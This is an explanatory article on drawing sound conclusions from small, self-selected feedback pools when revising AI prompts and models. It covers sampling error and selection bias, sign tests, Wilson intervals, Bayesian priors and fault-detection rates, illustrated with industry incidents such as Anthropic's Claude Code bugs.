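# Drawing conclusions from small, self-selected feedback when improving AI models and prompts

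## What a feedback pool is and how it can mislead

Developers often improve AI systems by trial and error. They change something, show the result to some people, and keep the change if those people seem to like it. Those people and their judgments make up a *feedback pool*. A *rater* is anyone who contributes a judgment, whether a paid annotator, a volunteer tester or a user who clicks a rating button. Feedback pools are often small, and raters have usually chosen to take part. Either problem can lead a developer to keep the wrong version, and fixing one does not fix the other.

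### The loop of change and reaction

The prompt is the easiest thing to change, especially the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. A developer can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule called the reward signal rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The developer can change that rule too. Each version being compared is a *variant*. After seeing the reactions to a new variant, the developer keeps it or goes back to the old one.

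Anthropic went through this loop in April 2026 with a short addition to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's new model was wordy, so staff told it to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no problem, and the instruction shipped on April 16. Users were already complaining about the tool for other reasons. While investigating those complaints, staff ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction on April 20.

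Bigger changes go through the same process with more steps. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Staff test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them into one candidate. The candidate goes through automated tests, safety checks, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and a trial on a small number of users. The process can also run with hardly any human deliberation. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, converts users' reactions to its current model into reward signals, retrains the model, runs automated tests and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. In one comparison, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages to the retrained model. A dozen testers would never notice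 a change that small, but Cursor can detect it because it collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction per cycle.

### Where the reactions come from

The first rater is normally the developer. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on top of language models, and 12 of them said they begin with "vibe checks", which means informally trying out the system to see how it feels. Some are methodical. One designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and scored each answer out of ten in a spreadsheet, but still conceded that it came down to vibes. A developer's own impressions are quick, take little effort, and often pick up things no metric covers. But they come from one person, who usually wrote the new prompt and knows which answers it produced.

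The next group is friends and volunteers, often from a Discord server (a group chat) that has grown up around the product. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, does this on a large scale. In *V8 Rating Party!*, it asked its community to pick the more beautiful image in each pair, or press "skip" if unsure, to help finish version 8 of its model. In *V8.1 Updates*, it said the ratings had also helped improve the next version. The people who take part are fans with spare time. That may be fine if most of a product's customers are fans too, but it is more of a problem if the company hopes to attract other people.

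Users rarely press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, even though the buttons are available to everyone in principle. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found ratings on only about 200 of about 36,000 turns (0.6%) in nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. They attribute this to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives a rate of under 2% of reports for an AI research assistant.

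Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, think users press the feedback button because something delighted them or, far more often, because something broke. That suggests most ratings would be thumbs down, yet *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzes 563,612 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which 79.8% of the ratings were positive. Both can be true. If 95% of all conversations had gone well, a pool with 80% thumbs up would still contain four times as many unhappy users as a representative sample of the same size. The share of thumbs up alone cannot show which kind of user is over-represented, or by how much.

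A pool of complaints from forums and feedback forms doesn't show how many users are satisfied. The complaints can still be very valuable. Anthropic says that users' reports and specific, reproducible examples allowed it to find three separate faults in Claude Code, though it found the early reports hard to tell apart from the normal variation in user feedback. The tone of a comment is also a poor guide to how satisfied its writer is. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compares comments with satisfaction scores in two product surveys, and many people who gave high scores had written something negative, probably in the hope that someone would fix it.

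In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives some users the old variant and others the new one, then compares how the two groups behave. Random assignment helps because users don't pick their own variant, but the feedback within each group can still be self-selected. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the things it compares in these tests, and those ratings come only from users who choose to give them. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 looked good in one such test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

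Finally, a developer can get feedback from the users of someone else's website. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public site where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone may take part and vote as often as they like, and companies test unreleased model variants there under codenames. This pool is far larger than any Discord server could supply, but it still consists of people who enjoy comparing chatbots, using whatever prompts occur to them.

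### Nine out of twelve

A developer without this machinery might rewrite a system prompt and show 12 volunteers the answers from the old prompt, A, and the new one, B. Nine volunteers prefer B's answer and three prefer A's. The developer then has to decide whether B should go live.

A three-to-one preference among twelve volunteers could be chance, even though it looks like a clear win. If the two prompts were equally good, each volunteer's choice would in effect be a coin toss, and twelve coin tosses don't reliably split six and six.

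A less obvious problem is that these twelve people may not be typical users. If they answered a call on the project's Discord server, they probably use the product more than most, know its quirks, and perhaps want the developer to succeed. A prompt that produces terse, expert answers might delight them but lose newcomers.

The volunteers' preferences also depend on the questions they tried. The developer may have chosen questions that B had been written to handle, or the volunteers may have brought their own. People differ both in what they try and in what they value. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) rewrote standard programming problems to suit different kinds of user, then had AI judges compare two models' answers from each user's point of view. For a simulated beginner, one model won 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the rewritten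 ones. Rewording the problems without tailoring them to anyone raised the figure only to 6%. The users were simulated, so the exact numbers should not be given much weight for real users. But if tailoring the questions can change which model wins, "nine preferred B" means little until we know what the nine were asking.

Even when raters are perfectly representative of users, the outputs they rate may not be representative of the model. Midjourney told volunteers at its rating party that the images did not represent the coming model, version 8, and that some were deliberately plain or bad because they were meant to teach the system about taste. Votes on those images were useful for training but could not show how good version 8 would be.

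### More people, or different people

The first two worries correspond to two kinds of error. *Sampling error* is the chance difference between a pool's result and the population's, and it shrinks as the pool gains independent judgments. *Selection bias* is the difference that arises because people who respond differ from people who don't.

Suppose 70% of the sort of people who volunteer for such tests would prefer B, but only 45% of all users would. In a pool of 12 volunteers, seven, nine or ten might prefer B, depending on who happened to be online. This variation is sampling error. Adding ten thousand volunteers of the same kind would nearly eliminate it, but the result would settle very close to 70% rather than move towards 45%. The developer would know precisely what volunteers like, and would ship the prompt that most users like less. Twelve users chosen at random from all users, all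 of whom agreed to answer, would give a result with no selection bias but a lot of sampling error.

The second kind of error can be much larger than the first. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose quality was 34% according to the average of the ratings, but 83% according to an estimate that corrected for who responds. The higher figure comes from a statistical model rather than a direct count, so it deserves some caution. Still, no plausible refinement of the model would close the 49-point gap, and neither would collecting more ratings.

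### The vocabulary of small samples

Selection bias is relative to a *target population*, which is the users and uses for which the developer wants the change to be better. Uses matter as much as users, since the same person may want brevity when fixing code and patience when learning to cook. For the developer with 12 volunteers, the target population might be everyone who will use the assistant over the next few months and the questions they will bring. Unless the developer describes this population, nobody can tell whether the volunteers resemble it.

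A *decisive judgment* is a comparison in which the rater picks one answer rather than calling a tie. All 12 in the example are decisive. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) discards ties and uses only the decisive judgments. This simplifies the arithmetic and gives the evidence its most favorable reading, but it loses information. If another 40 volunteers had seen no difference between A and B, the score among decisive judgments would still be nine to three, but the developer would have learned that most people cannot tell the prompts apart.

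The *preference margin* is how far the true share preferring one version lies from 50%. If 56% of the target population would choose B, the margin is 0.06. If 9 of 12 responses favor B, the observed share is 75% and the observed margin is 0.25. The developer wants to know the true margin, which could be much smaller or could favor A.

The *p-value* for a nine-to-three split is the probability of a split at least that lopsided if people have no preference between A and B on the whole, the volunteers are a random sample, and each judged independently. People often misread it as the probability that B is no better than A. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that the calculation depends on all its assumptions, so a small p-value could mean that any of them is false. A tiny p-value from ten thousand self-selected Discord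 volunteers is good evidence that at least one assumption is false, but it may well be the assumption of random sampling rather than the assumption of no preference.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range of values for the true share that fit the data reasonably well, meaning that a test of any value in the range would give a p-value above 0.05. If many developers ran sound tests and computed such intervals, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. This doesn't mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, but that many still overstate how certain an interval is. The interval allows only for sampling error, so a biased pool can yield a narrow interval around the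 wrong number.

Estimating the probability that B is better requires a starting point, called a *prior probability*, which is how likely the claim seemed before the data came in. A *posterior probability* is how likely the claim is after taking the data into account. A developer who has seen most past rewrites make no difference should start out skeptical of this one. After the same nine votes out of 12, that developer should still be less convinced than a colleague who expected the rewrite to help. The approach is meant to work this way, but it requires people to state their priors so that others can dispute them.

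*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. "Detects" usually means that the p-value is at or below a cutoff fixed in advance, commonly 0.05. Power depends on the size of the difference, so a test with 12 raters may have decent power to detect a very lopsided preference and almost none to detect a margin of 0.06. A developer learns very little when a test with low power finds no difference. Lee argues that inconclusive comparisons between models often have too few judgments for the margin involved, and that developers should not take them as proof that the two versions are equally good.

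## Separating reports of faults from statements of preference

Suppose one of the three volunteers who preferred prompt A explains why. The volunteer had asked for a command to delete inactive accounts from a database, and B's answer would have deleted every account. The developer puts the same question to B and gets the same command. B therefore has a fault, even though nine of the 12 volunteers preferred it and the person who found the fault came from a Discord server.

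The volunteer's report establishes an *existence claim*, that B fails on at least one question under at least one set of conditions. One confirmed example is enough to establish this. "Most users prefer B" and "B gives dangerous commands in 2% of sessions" are *rate claims*. They describe how common something is in the target population, and both sampling error and selection bias can invalidate them. The volunteer's report doesn't show how often B fails this way, or even that B is worse than A in this respect, since A may make the same mistake on other questions or on another try at the same question.

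Selection still affects which faults get reported. Twelve experienced users may never ask the questions that give newcomers trouble, and then nobody reports the faults those questions would reveal.

Some comments could report a fault or state a preference. "Too short" might mean that the answer left out a necessary step, or that the reader enjoys longer answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) separates the two by asking whether the correction should apply to every future user who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, the complaint is about that person's wishes. A language model applied this criterion to critical feedback from real conversations and judged that 47.9% of it qualified. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its verdicts. By this criterion,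 about half of the critical feedback reflected individual taste or circumstance. Other feedback is too vague to sort until the developer asks for an example, such as the sense among some expert testers that OpenAI's GPT-4o update was slightly off.

### How many testers it takes to find a fault

If a fault affects a share *p* of users, the chance that a randomly chosen user doesn't run into it is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent users all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

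| Share of users affected | 5 testers | 12 testers | 30 testers | 100 testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 96% | over 99% |
| 2% | 10% | 22% | 45% | 87% |

The first row is the origin of a famous rule of thumb in usability testing, where researchers watch people use software. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the formula to data from 11 studies and found that a single test user or expert evaluator revealed, on average, 31% of the problems in an interface. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, concluded that five users find about 85% of the problems and that companies should test with no more than five at a time. He recommended that a company that can afford 15 users run three tests of five and fix the problems after each one. After the second test,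 only about 2% of the original problems would remain undiscovered, and the later tests would also show whether the fixes had worked or caused new problems.

The 31% is an average over studies that ranged from 12% to 58%. At 12%, five users would find only 47% of the problems. The study with the 12% figure tested a suite of office programs on 15 people, who ran into 145 problems. Of those problems, 76 affected only one person each, which suggests that testing more people would have revealed many more.

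Averaging over faults within a single product also makes the formula too optimistic. If half of a product's faults affect 60% of users and the other half affect 2%, the average is still 31%. But five users would find 99% of the common faults and 10% of the rare ones, or 54% overall, because the later testers mostly find faults that the first ones already found.

The share of problems a small group finds also depends on who happens to be in it. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%.

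These objections apply more to the slogan than to the advice behind it. Nielsen wanted cheap, repeated improvement, and in one of the 1993 paper's worked examples the benefit per dollar peaked at four evaluations, although as many as 16 were still worth their cost. Nielsen also limited the formula to similar users who use the product in similar ways, and recommended three or four people from each group when there are two distinct groups. The claim that survives is roughly the one in *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, by the research firm MeasuringU, that five users reveal 85% of the problems that affect more than a third of people, and that a change of users or tasks means starting over. Userfocus, a company that trains user researchers, calculates that reaching the same 85% takes 18 people for a problem that affects one user in ten.

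Testers of an AI model probably have a harder job than Nielsen's test users. In a usability test, everyone attempts the same few tasks while a researcher watches for signs of trouble. Volunteers testing a chatbot usually bring their own questions, and the model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The volunteers also have to notice errors themselves, which is difficult when a wrong answer is fluent and sounds confident. The *p* in the formula is therefore often small. It would take 94 testers to have an 85% chance of finding a fault that shows up for 2% of them. A dozen volunteers are useful for finding glaring faults, but they can't show that a prompt has no others.

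### Reading silence

If the developer watches 30 sessions with prompt B and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be well above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true failure rate. The highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean record is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. It is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 30 sessions, the rule gives 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). For 12 clean sessions, the exact limit is about 22%, and it takes around 300 to bring the limit down to 1%.

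The rule assumes that the sessions are independent, that they resemble the target population, and that somebody would have noticed each failure. A developer learns much less from thirty sessions by three enthusiastic friends than from thirty sessions by thirty different users.

That last assumption doesn't hold when the developer releases B and waits for complaints. Suppose only one affected user in 20 reports the fault. If B failed for all of 30 users, the chance that none of them would complain is 0.95^30, or about 21%. The developer would need about 60 users, all silent, to have decent evidence that B doesn't fail for everyone. If B fails for 10% of users, each user has a one-in-200 chance of both meeting the fault and reporting it, so the developer would need about 600 users to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one complaint.

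A small product can therefore have a serious fault and receive few or no complaints about it. The one-in-20 figure is only an illustration, and real reporting rates depend on how annoying the fault is and how easy it is to complain. The response ratio (how many times more likely a dissatisfied user is to leave feedback than a satisfied one) doesn't give the reporting rate either, because it can be high even when both groups almost never write.

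### Complaints that the tests did not confirm

Anthropic has twice traced scattered complaints to faults that its own testing had missed. In the first case, on August 5, 2025, a bug began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Two more bugs arrived in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes kept the model from choosing the most likely next word. Then a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the first bug much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

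Anthropic's evaluations, the automated tests it uses to measure quality, didn't detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an answer can pass even though something went wrong along the way. The complaints were also confusing because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules kept engineers from looking freely at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback.

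The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes developers sharing examples of bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and speculation that Anthropic was limiting the model's quality to save resources. According to Anthropic, something had broken, but not for the reason users suspected. This is common with fault reports, because users can usually describe a symptom well but can't inspect the servers to find its cause.

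The second case was the wave of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had canceled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." A comment like that may be fair, but an engineer can't do much with it. One set of symptoms had a very specific cause, a bug in a change that Anthropic released on March 26. The change was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the tool went on clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product all missed the bug. An unrelated internal experiment and a change to the display also made it hard to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find the cause.

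Other users in the same wave of complaints disagreed with a trade-off. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the tool appear frozen. In its tests, medium gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, it restored the higher default on April 7.

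Reproducing the reported behavior couldn't settle that question, since everybody agreed on what the change did. The company needed to know how many users would rather wait for a better answer, and it had poor evidence on both sides. The users who complained had selected themselves, and those who stayed on medium may have liked it or may never have looked at the setting. Reverting could well have been the right decision, but the complaints alone don't show that most users wanted it.

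Both postmortems also make complaints in general look more reliable than they are, because a company has good reason to write publicly about complaints that uncovered real bugs and little reason to write about those that led nowhere. The two cases show that evaluations can miss faults that users notice, but we can't use them to estimate what share of complaints are about real faults.

### When an automated judge misses the repair

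Once a developer has a credible report of a fault, the next step is to fix it and check that the new version is better. Many developers leave this check to an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that this approach can fail badly.

The researchers began with 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and answers from a strong model. Another model introduced errors into the answers by reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping one name for another, or inverting a logical condition, which produced 2,000 faulty answers. It also wrote feedback that a user might give. The same model and a much smaller one then tried to improve each faulty answer with and without the feedback. The researchers repeated the exercise with feedback from 1,000 real conversations.

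With feedback, the large model fixed 95.6% of the planted errors, compared with 86.3% without. The small model's rate rose from under half to about four-fifths. On the real conversations, the large model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small one's from 26% to 53%. Feedback that pointed out the problem without explaining how to fix it still helped. A bare statement that something was wrong also helped, but it raised the large model's rate only to 89.7%.

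The researchers then picked out the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. An LLM judge should prefer the fixed answer every time. For the large model's revisions, it did so in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and only 34% of cases with real errors. In the rest, it chose the unfixed answer or called a tie. The same kind of judge had almost always preferred the original answer to the faulty copy when the planted error was the only difference between them. When the two answers differed in many other ways, the judge seems to have overlooked the error and rewarded style. Judges also did worse on errors that a model couldn't find without help, where a user's report is most valuable.

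The numbers from real conversations are less reliable than the others. A language model checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its agreement with a human, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations. The design also favors the most detailed feedback, because the checker looked for exactly the correction that the feedback had spelled out. But these weaknesses don't easily explain the judge's failures on the planted errors, so a developer shouldn't discard a repair because an LLM judge prefers the old answer.

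### From a complaint to a rate

A developer who receives a fault report should first try to reproduce it with the same input and the same version of the prompt and model. One attempt isn't enough, because a model's output can vary on the same input. If a fault appears on one try in ten, there is a 59% chance that five tries will all miss it, and it takes 29 tries to bring that chance below 5%.

The developer should also record the full conversation, model version, system prompt, settings, platform, and anything unusual about the session. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so anyone testing in a fresh session would have missed it. If the developer can't see users' conversations, the feedback form should let people attach one.

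The next step is to turn the report into a test that fails on the faulty version and passes on a repaired one. For the database command, the test could check whether the answer restricts the deletion to inactive accounts. This narrow check avoids the trouble with LLM judges because it doesn't involve judging which answer is better overall. In 2025, Anthropic similarly added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

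The developer can measure how common the fault is only after this step, by running the test with both prompts on a random sample of relevant real sessions. The result depends on whether the developer counts requests or users. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report written while the investigation was still going on, describes one bug as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Yet about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server during the incident. Both figures are informative, but the second comes closer to answering a user who asks how many people had the problem.

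If B deletes too many accounts more often than A does, the developer may be able to fix it by adding one sentence to the prompt. That makes a new variant, so the developer has to run the new test and all the old ones again. The nine volunteers voted for the earlier wording, so their votes apply to the revised prompt only to the extent that its other answers have stayed the same.

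## Reading a small count of preferences

For now, suppose that the 12 volunteers are a random sample of the target population and that each judged independently. Then there is no selection bias, and only sampling error could make the nine-to-three vote misleading.

### The sign test

If the two prompts were equally good, each choice would be a coin toss. Twelve tosses can land in 2^12 = 4,096 equally likely ways. Nine votes for B can happen in 220 of them, ten in 66, eleven in 12, and twelve in one. That makes 299 ways to get nine or more, or 7.3%. Nine or more votes for A would be just as lopsided, so the developer doubles the figure to get 14.6%, which is the p-value of the exact two-sided *sign test*. About one in seven twelve-vote comparisons of equally good prompts would end at least this lopsided.

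Some developers only care whether B is better, so they would rather not double the one-sided p-value, which leaves it at 0.073. This is legitimate if they chose the one-sided test before seeing any votes. If they choose it afterwards, they'll test whichever side is ahead, and their real rate of false alarms will be twice what they think.

Ten of 12 is the smallest majority with a two-sided p-value below 0.05, at 0.039. One volunteer changing sides would have moved the result across that threshold, which is a good reason not to treat 0.05 as the difference between knowing and not knowing. Because votes are whole numbers, no cutoff for 12 raters has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. Requiring at least ten votes gives 3.9%, and requiring at least nine gives 14.6%.

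### The Wilson interval

The p-value concerns only one possible true share, 50%. An interval covers the rest. For small counts the usual recommendation is the *Wilson interval*, which contains every true share that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a result.) With *s* for the observed share, *n* for the number of decisive judgments and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

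(*s* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

When nine of 12 votes favor B, *s* is 0.75 and the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.91. The true preference margin could reasonably be anything from 0.03 in A's favor to 0.41 in B's. The middle of the interval is 0.69 because the formula moves the observed share toward one half, and moves it further when there are fewer votes.

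The textbook interval, *s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), is simpler. Here it runs from 0.505 to 0.995, so it excludes 50%, and a developer using it would conclude that B had won. The two formulas give different results because the size of chance variation depends on the true share. If the true share were 50%, the standard error with 12 raters would be 0.144, and the observed 75% would be 1.73 standard errors away, too close to rule out 50%. The textbook formula uses the standard error for a true share of 75%, which is 0.125, so 50% is two standard errors away, just beyond the 1.96 limit.

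Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook 95% interval contains the true share. With 12 observations and a true share of 50%, it does so only 85.4% of the time. The other 14.6% equals the sign test's p-value for a nine-to-three split, because the interval excludes 50% exactly when the split is nine to three or more uneven. More data doesn't reliably improve the coverage, which is 95.1% with 17 observations, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one.

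The same problem affects tests of language models. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that the usual error bars are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. Those error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. The researchers simulated 80,000 sets of right and wrong answers, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions in each, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the model's true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. On a real test with 20 questions, some of the usual intervals extended past 100%, and others had zero width because a model had got every question right or every question wrong.

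The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval both did well in these simulations. The Bayesian interval had an advantage because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the uniform distribution it assumes. The Wilson interval doesn't assume that distribution and did about as well, so the case against the textbook formula doesn't depend on the choice of distribution. Bowyer and colleagues also deny that any particular sample size makes the formula safe. They see little reason to look for one, since the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse on large samples.

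None of these intervals helps if the judgments aren't independent. If each of the 12 volunteers had judged five questions, the 60 judgments would contain much less information than 60 independent ones, because one person's tastes affect all five. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar case, with several test questions about each passage of text. Only a Bayesian model that took the grouping into account gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

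### The probability that most people prefer B

To calculate the probability that B is better, the developer needs a prior probability for every possible true share of people who prefer B. A convenient choice is the *beta distribution*, a family of curves from 0 to 1, each described by two numbers. Beta(1,1) is flat, which makes every share equally likely. Larger equal numbers, as in Beta(20,20), concentrate the probability around one half. To update the prior, the developer adds the votes for B to the first number and the votes for A to the second, so nine votes for B and three for A turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(10,4). The area under that curve above one half is 0.954, so with the flat prior there is about a 95% probability that most people prefer B.

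A skeptical developer might start from Beta(20,20), which gives about a 95% probability that the true share is between 35% and 65%. This is the same as starting from the flat prior and seeing 38 earlier judgments split evenly. The 12 new votes update it to Beta(29,23), which gives a probability of about 0.80 that most people prefer B.

The table gives all three calculations for the possible results with 12 decisive judgments in which B is ahead.

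| Votes for B and A | Two-sided p-value | 95% Wilson interval for B's share | Probability most prefer B, flat prior | Same, skeptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | 0.77 | 0.32 to 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 8 and 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 to 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 9 and 3 | 0.146 | 0.47 to 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 and 2 | 0.039 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 11 and 1 | 0.006 | 0.65 to 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.92 |
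| 12 and 0 | 0.0005 | 0.76 to 1.00 | over 0.99 | 0.95 |

The same nine votes give a p-value of 0.146, well above 0.05, and a 95% probability that B is preferred, but the arithmetic behind the two is nearly identical. Halving the p-value, because the probability concerns only a preference for B, gives 0.073. That figure includes the whole 5.4% chance of getting exactly nine votes. Counting only half of that chance leaves 0.046, and 1 − 0.046 is 0.954. With a flat prior, this match is exact for every possible count.

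The p-value and the posterior probability don't conflict, because the p-value measures how often equally good prompts would produce such votes, and only the posterior probability depends on a prior. A developer could report both, along with the interval.

I would not take the flat prior's 95% at face value for an ordinary prompt rewrite.

The flat prior gives a 50% probability that the true share is above 75% or below 25%, but few rewrites divide users that sharply. The choice of prior matters even more for estimating the size of the preference. The probability that at least 60% of people prefer B is 83% with the flat prior and 27% with the skeptical prior. A developer with a record of past comparisons can use it to choose between such priors. How high the probability should be before B goes live depends on how harmful a mistake would be, which is covered in "Deciding whether the evidence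 is strong enough to act on".

### Ties

Suppose eight more volunteers try both prompts and see no difference. The sign test drops ties, so the p-value is still 0.146. Giving each prompt half of the ties would make the score 13 to 7 and raise the p-value to 0.26. That p-value is too high because the test treats the eight ties as coin tosses, when the developer assigned exactly four to each prompt.

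Dropping ties is the better choice for the test, but the Wilson interval of 0.47 to 0.91 then describes only people who have a preference. Among all 20 volunteers, 45% preferred B. The developer should decide how to treat ties before looking at the results, and report the number of ties along with the votes.

Removing the tie button doesn't solve the problem, because people with no preference would then guess or pick whichever answer came first. If the eight undecided volunteers guessed at random, the expected score would be 13 to 7 for B, and B's share would fall from 75% to about 65%.

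### Using the same questions for both versions

Each volunteer in the example compared two answers to the same question. Statisticians call such data *paired*. Pairing matters just as much when the developer grades each answer separately as a pass or a fail.

Suppose the developer tests both prompts on the same 40 questions. Both pass on 20, both fail on 8, only B passes on 9, and only A passes on 3. B's pass rate is 72.5% and A's is 57.5%. *McNemar's test* uses only the 12 questions on which the results differ, because the other 28 don't show which prompt is better. The exact form of the test is the sign test applied to those 12 questions, and the p-value is again 0.146.

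If the developer had given each prompt its own 40 questions and got the same pass rates, one prompt might have scored higher because its questions were easier. The standard error of the 15-point difference would also have been 10.5 points, compared with 8.3 points for the paired data. The developer would need about 60% more questions to get the same precision without pairing. Pairing helps because hard questions tend to be hard for both prompts. Bowyer and colleagues note that pairing could make the comparison less precise if each prompt tended to pass the questions the other failed, but that is unusual.

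The exact form of McNemar's test tends to give far fewer false alarms than its cutoff allows. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against reporting it at all. They recommend a variant called the *mid-p* test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. In one of their examples, a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, a lung problem appeared in seven children and disappeared in one. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference and a cutoff of 5%, the exact test gave false alarms 2.0% of the time on average. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

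That advice suits pass/fail grades better than preference votes. In all of the simulated scenarios, at least half of the pairs would be expected to agree, so the number of informative pairs varied from one simulated study to the next. When volunteers vote and nobody calls a tie, every pair is informative and the number is fixed. With eight such votes, a seven-to-one split is significant under the mid-p test, even though eight fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 7.0% of the time. The exact sign test is safer for votes with few or no ties. Nine votes out of 12 is not significant under either test, since even the mid-p value is 0.092.

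### Choosing a method for 15 to 100 items

Developers may also collect data other than preference votes and pass/fail grades. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to compare statistical methods for three kinds of score, and built the best-performing ones into evalstats, a free Python package. The simulations used invented data, some of it deliberately awkward, and small random samples from real benchmark results. For samples of 15 to 100 items, the package uses the following methods.

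| Kind of score | Interval for one version's average | Interval for the difference between two versions on the same items | Test of that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Wilson | Bonett–Price | McNemar mid-p |
| Continuous, from 0 to 1 | Logit-*t* | Logit-*t* | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Logit-*t* | Bayesian normal–inverse-gamma | Wilcoxon signed-rank |

The logit-*t* method stretches the scale so that its ends are infinitely far away, computes an ordinary interval there, and converts it back, so the result can't extend past the ends. The normal–inverse-gamma method is a Bayesian calculation with a weak prior on the average score and the spread of scores. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences between the two versions by size and checks whether the larger ones favor one version. All of these methods are for a single comparison, and comparing several variants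 needs a further correction.

Arawjo warns strongly against *bootstrap* intervals for fewer than 100 items. To make one, a developer draws many new samples from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and sees how much the average varies. The method is popular because it seems to assume little, but it can only reuse what is already in the data. If all 12 volunteers had chosen B, every new sample would also be unanimous, and the interval would run from 100% to 100%. For nine of 12, the basic version gives 50% to 100%.

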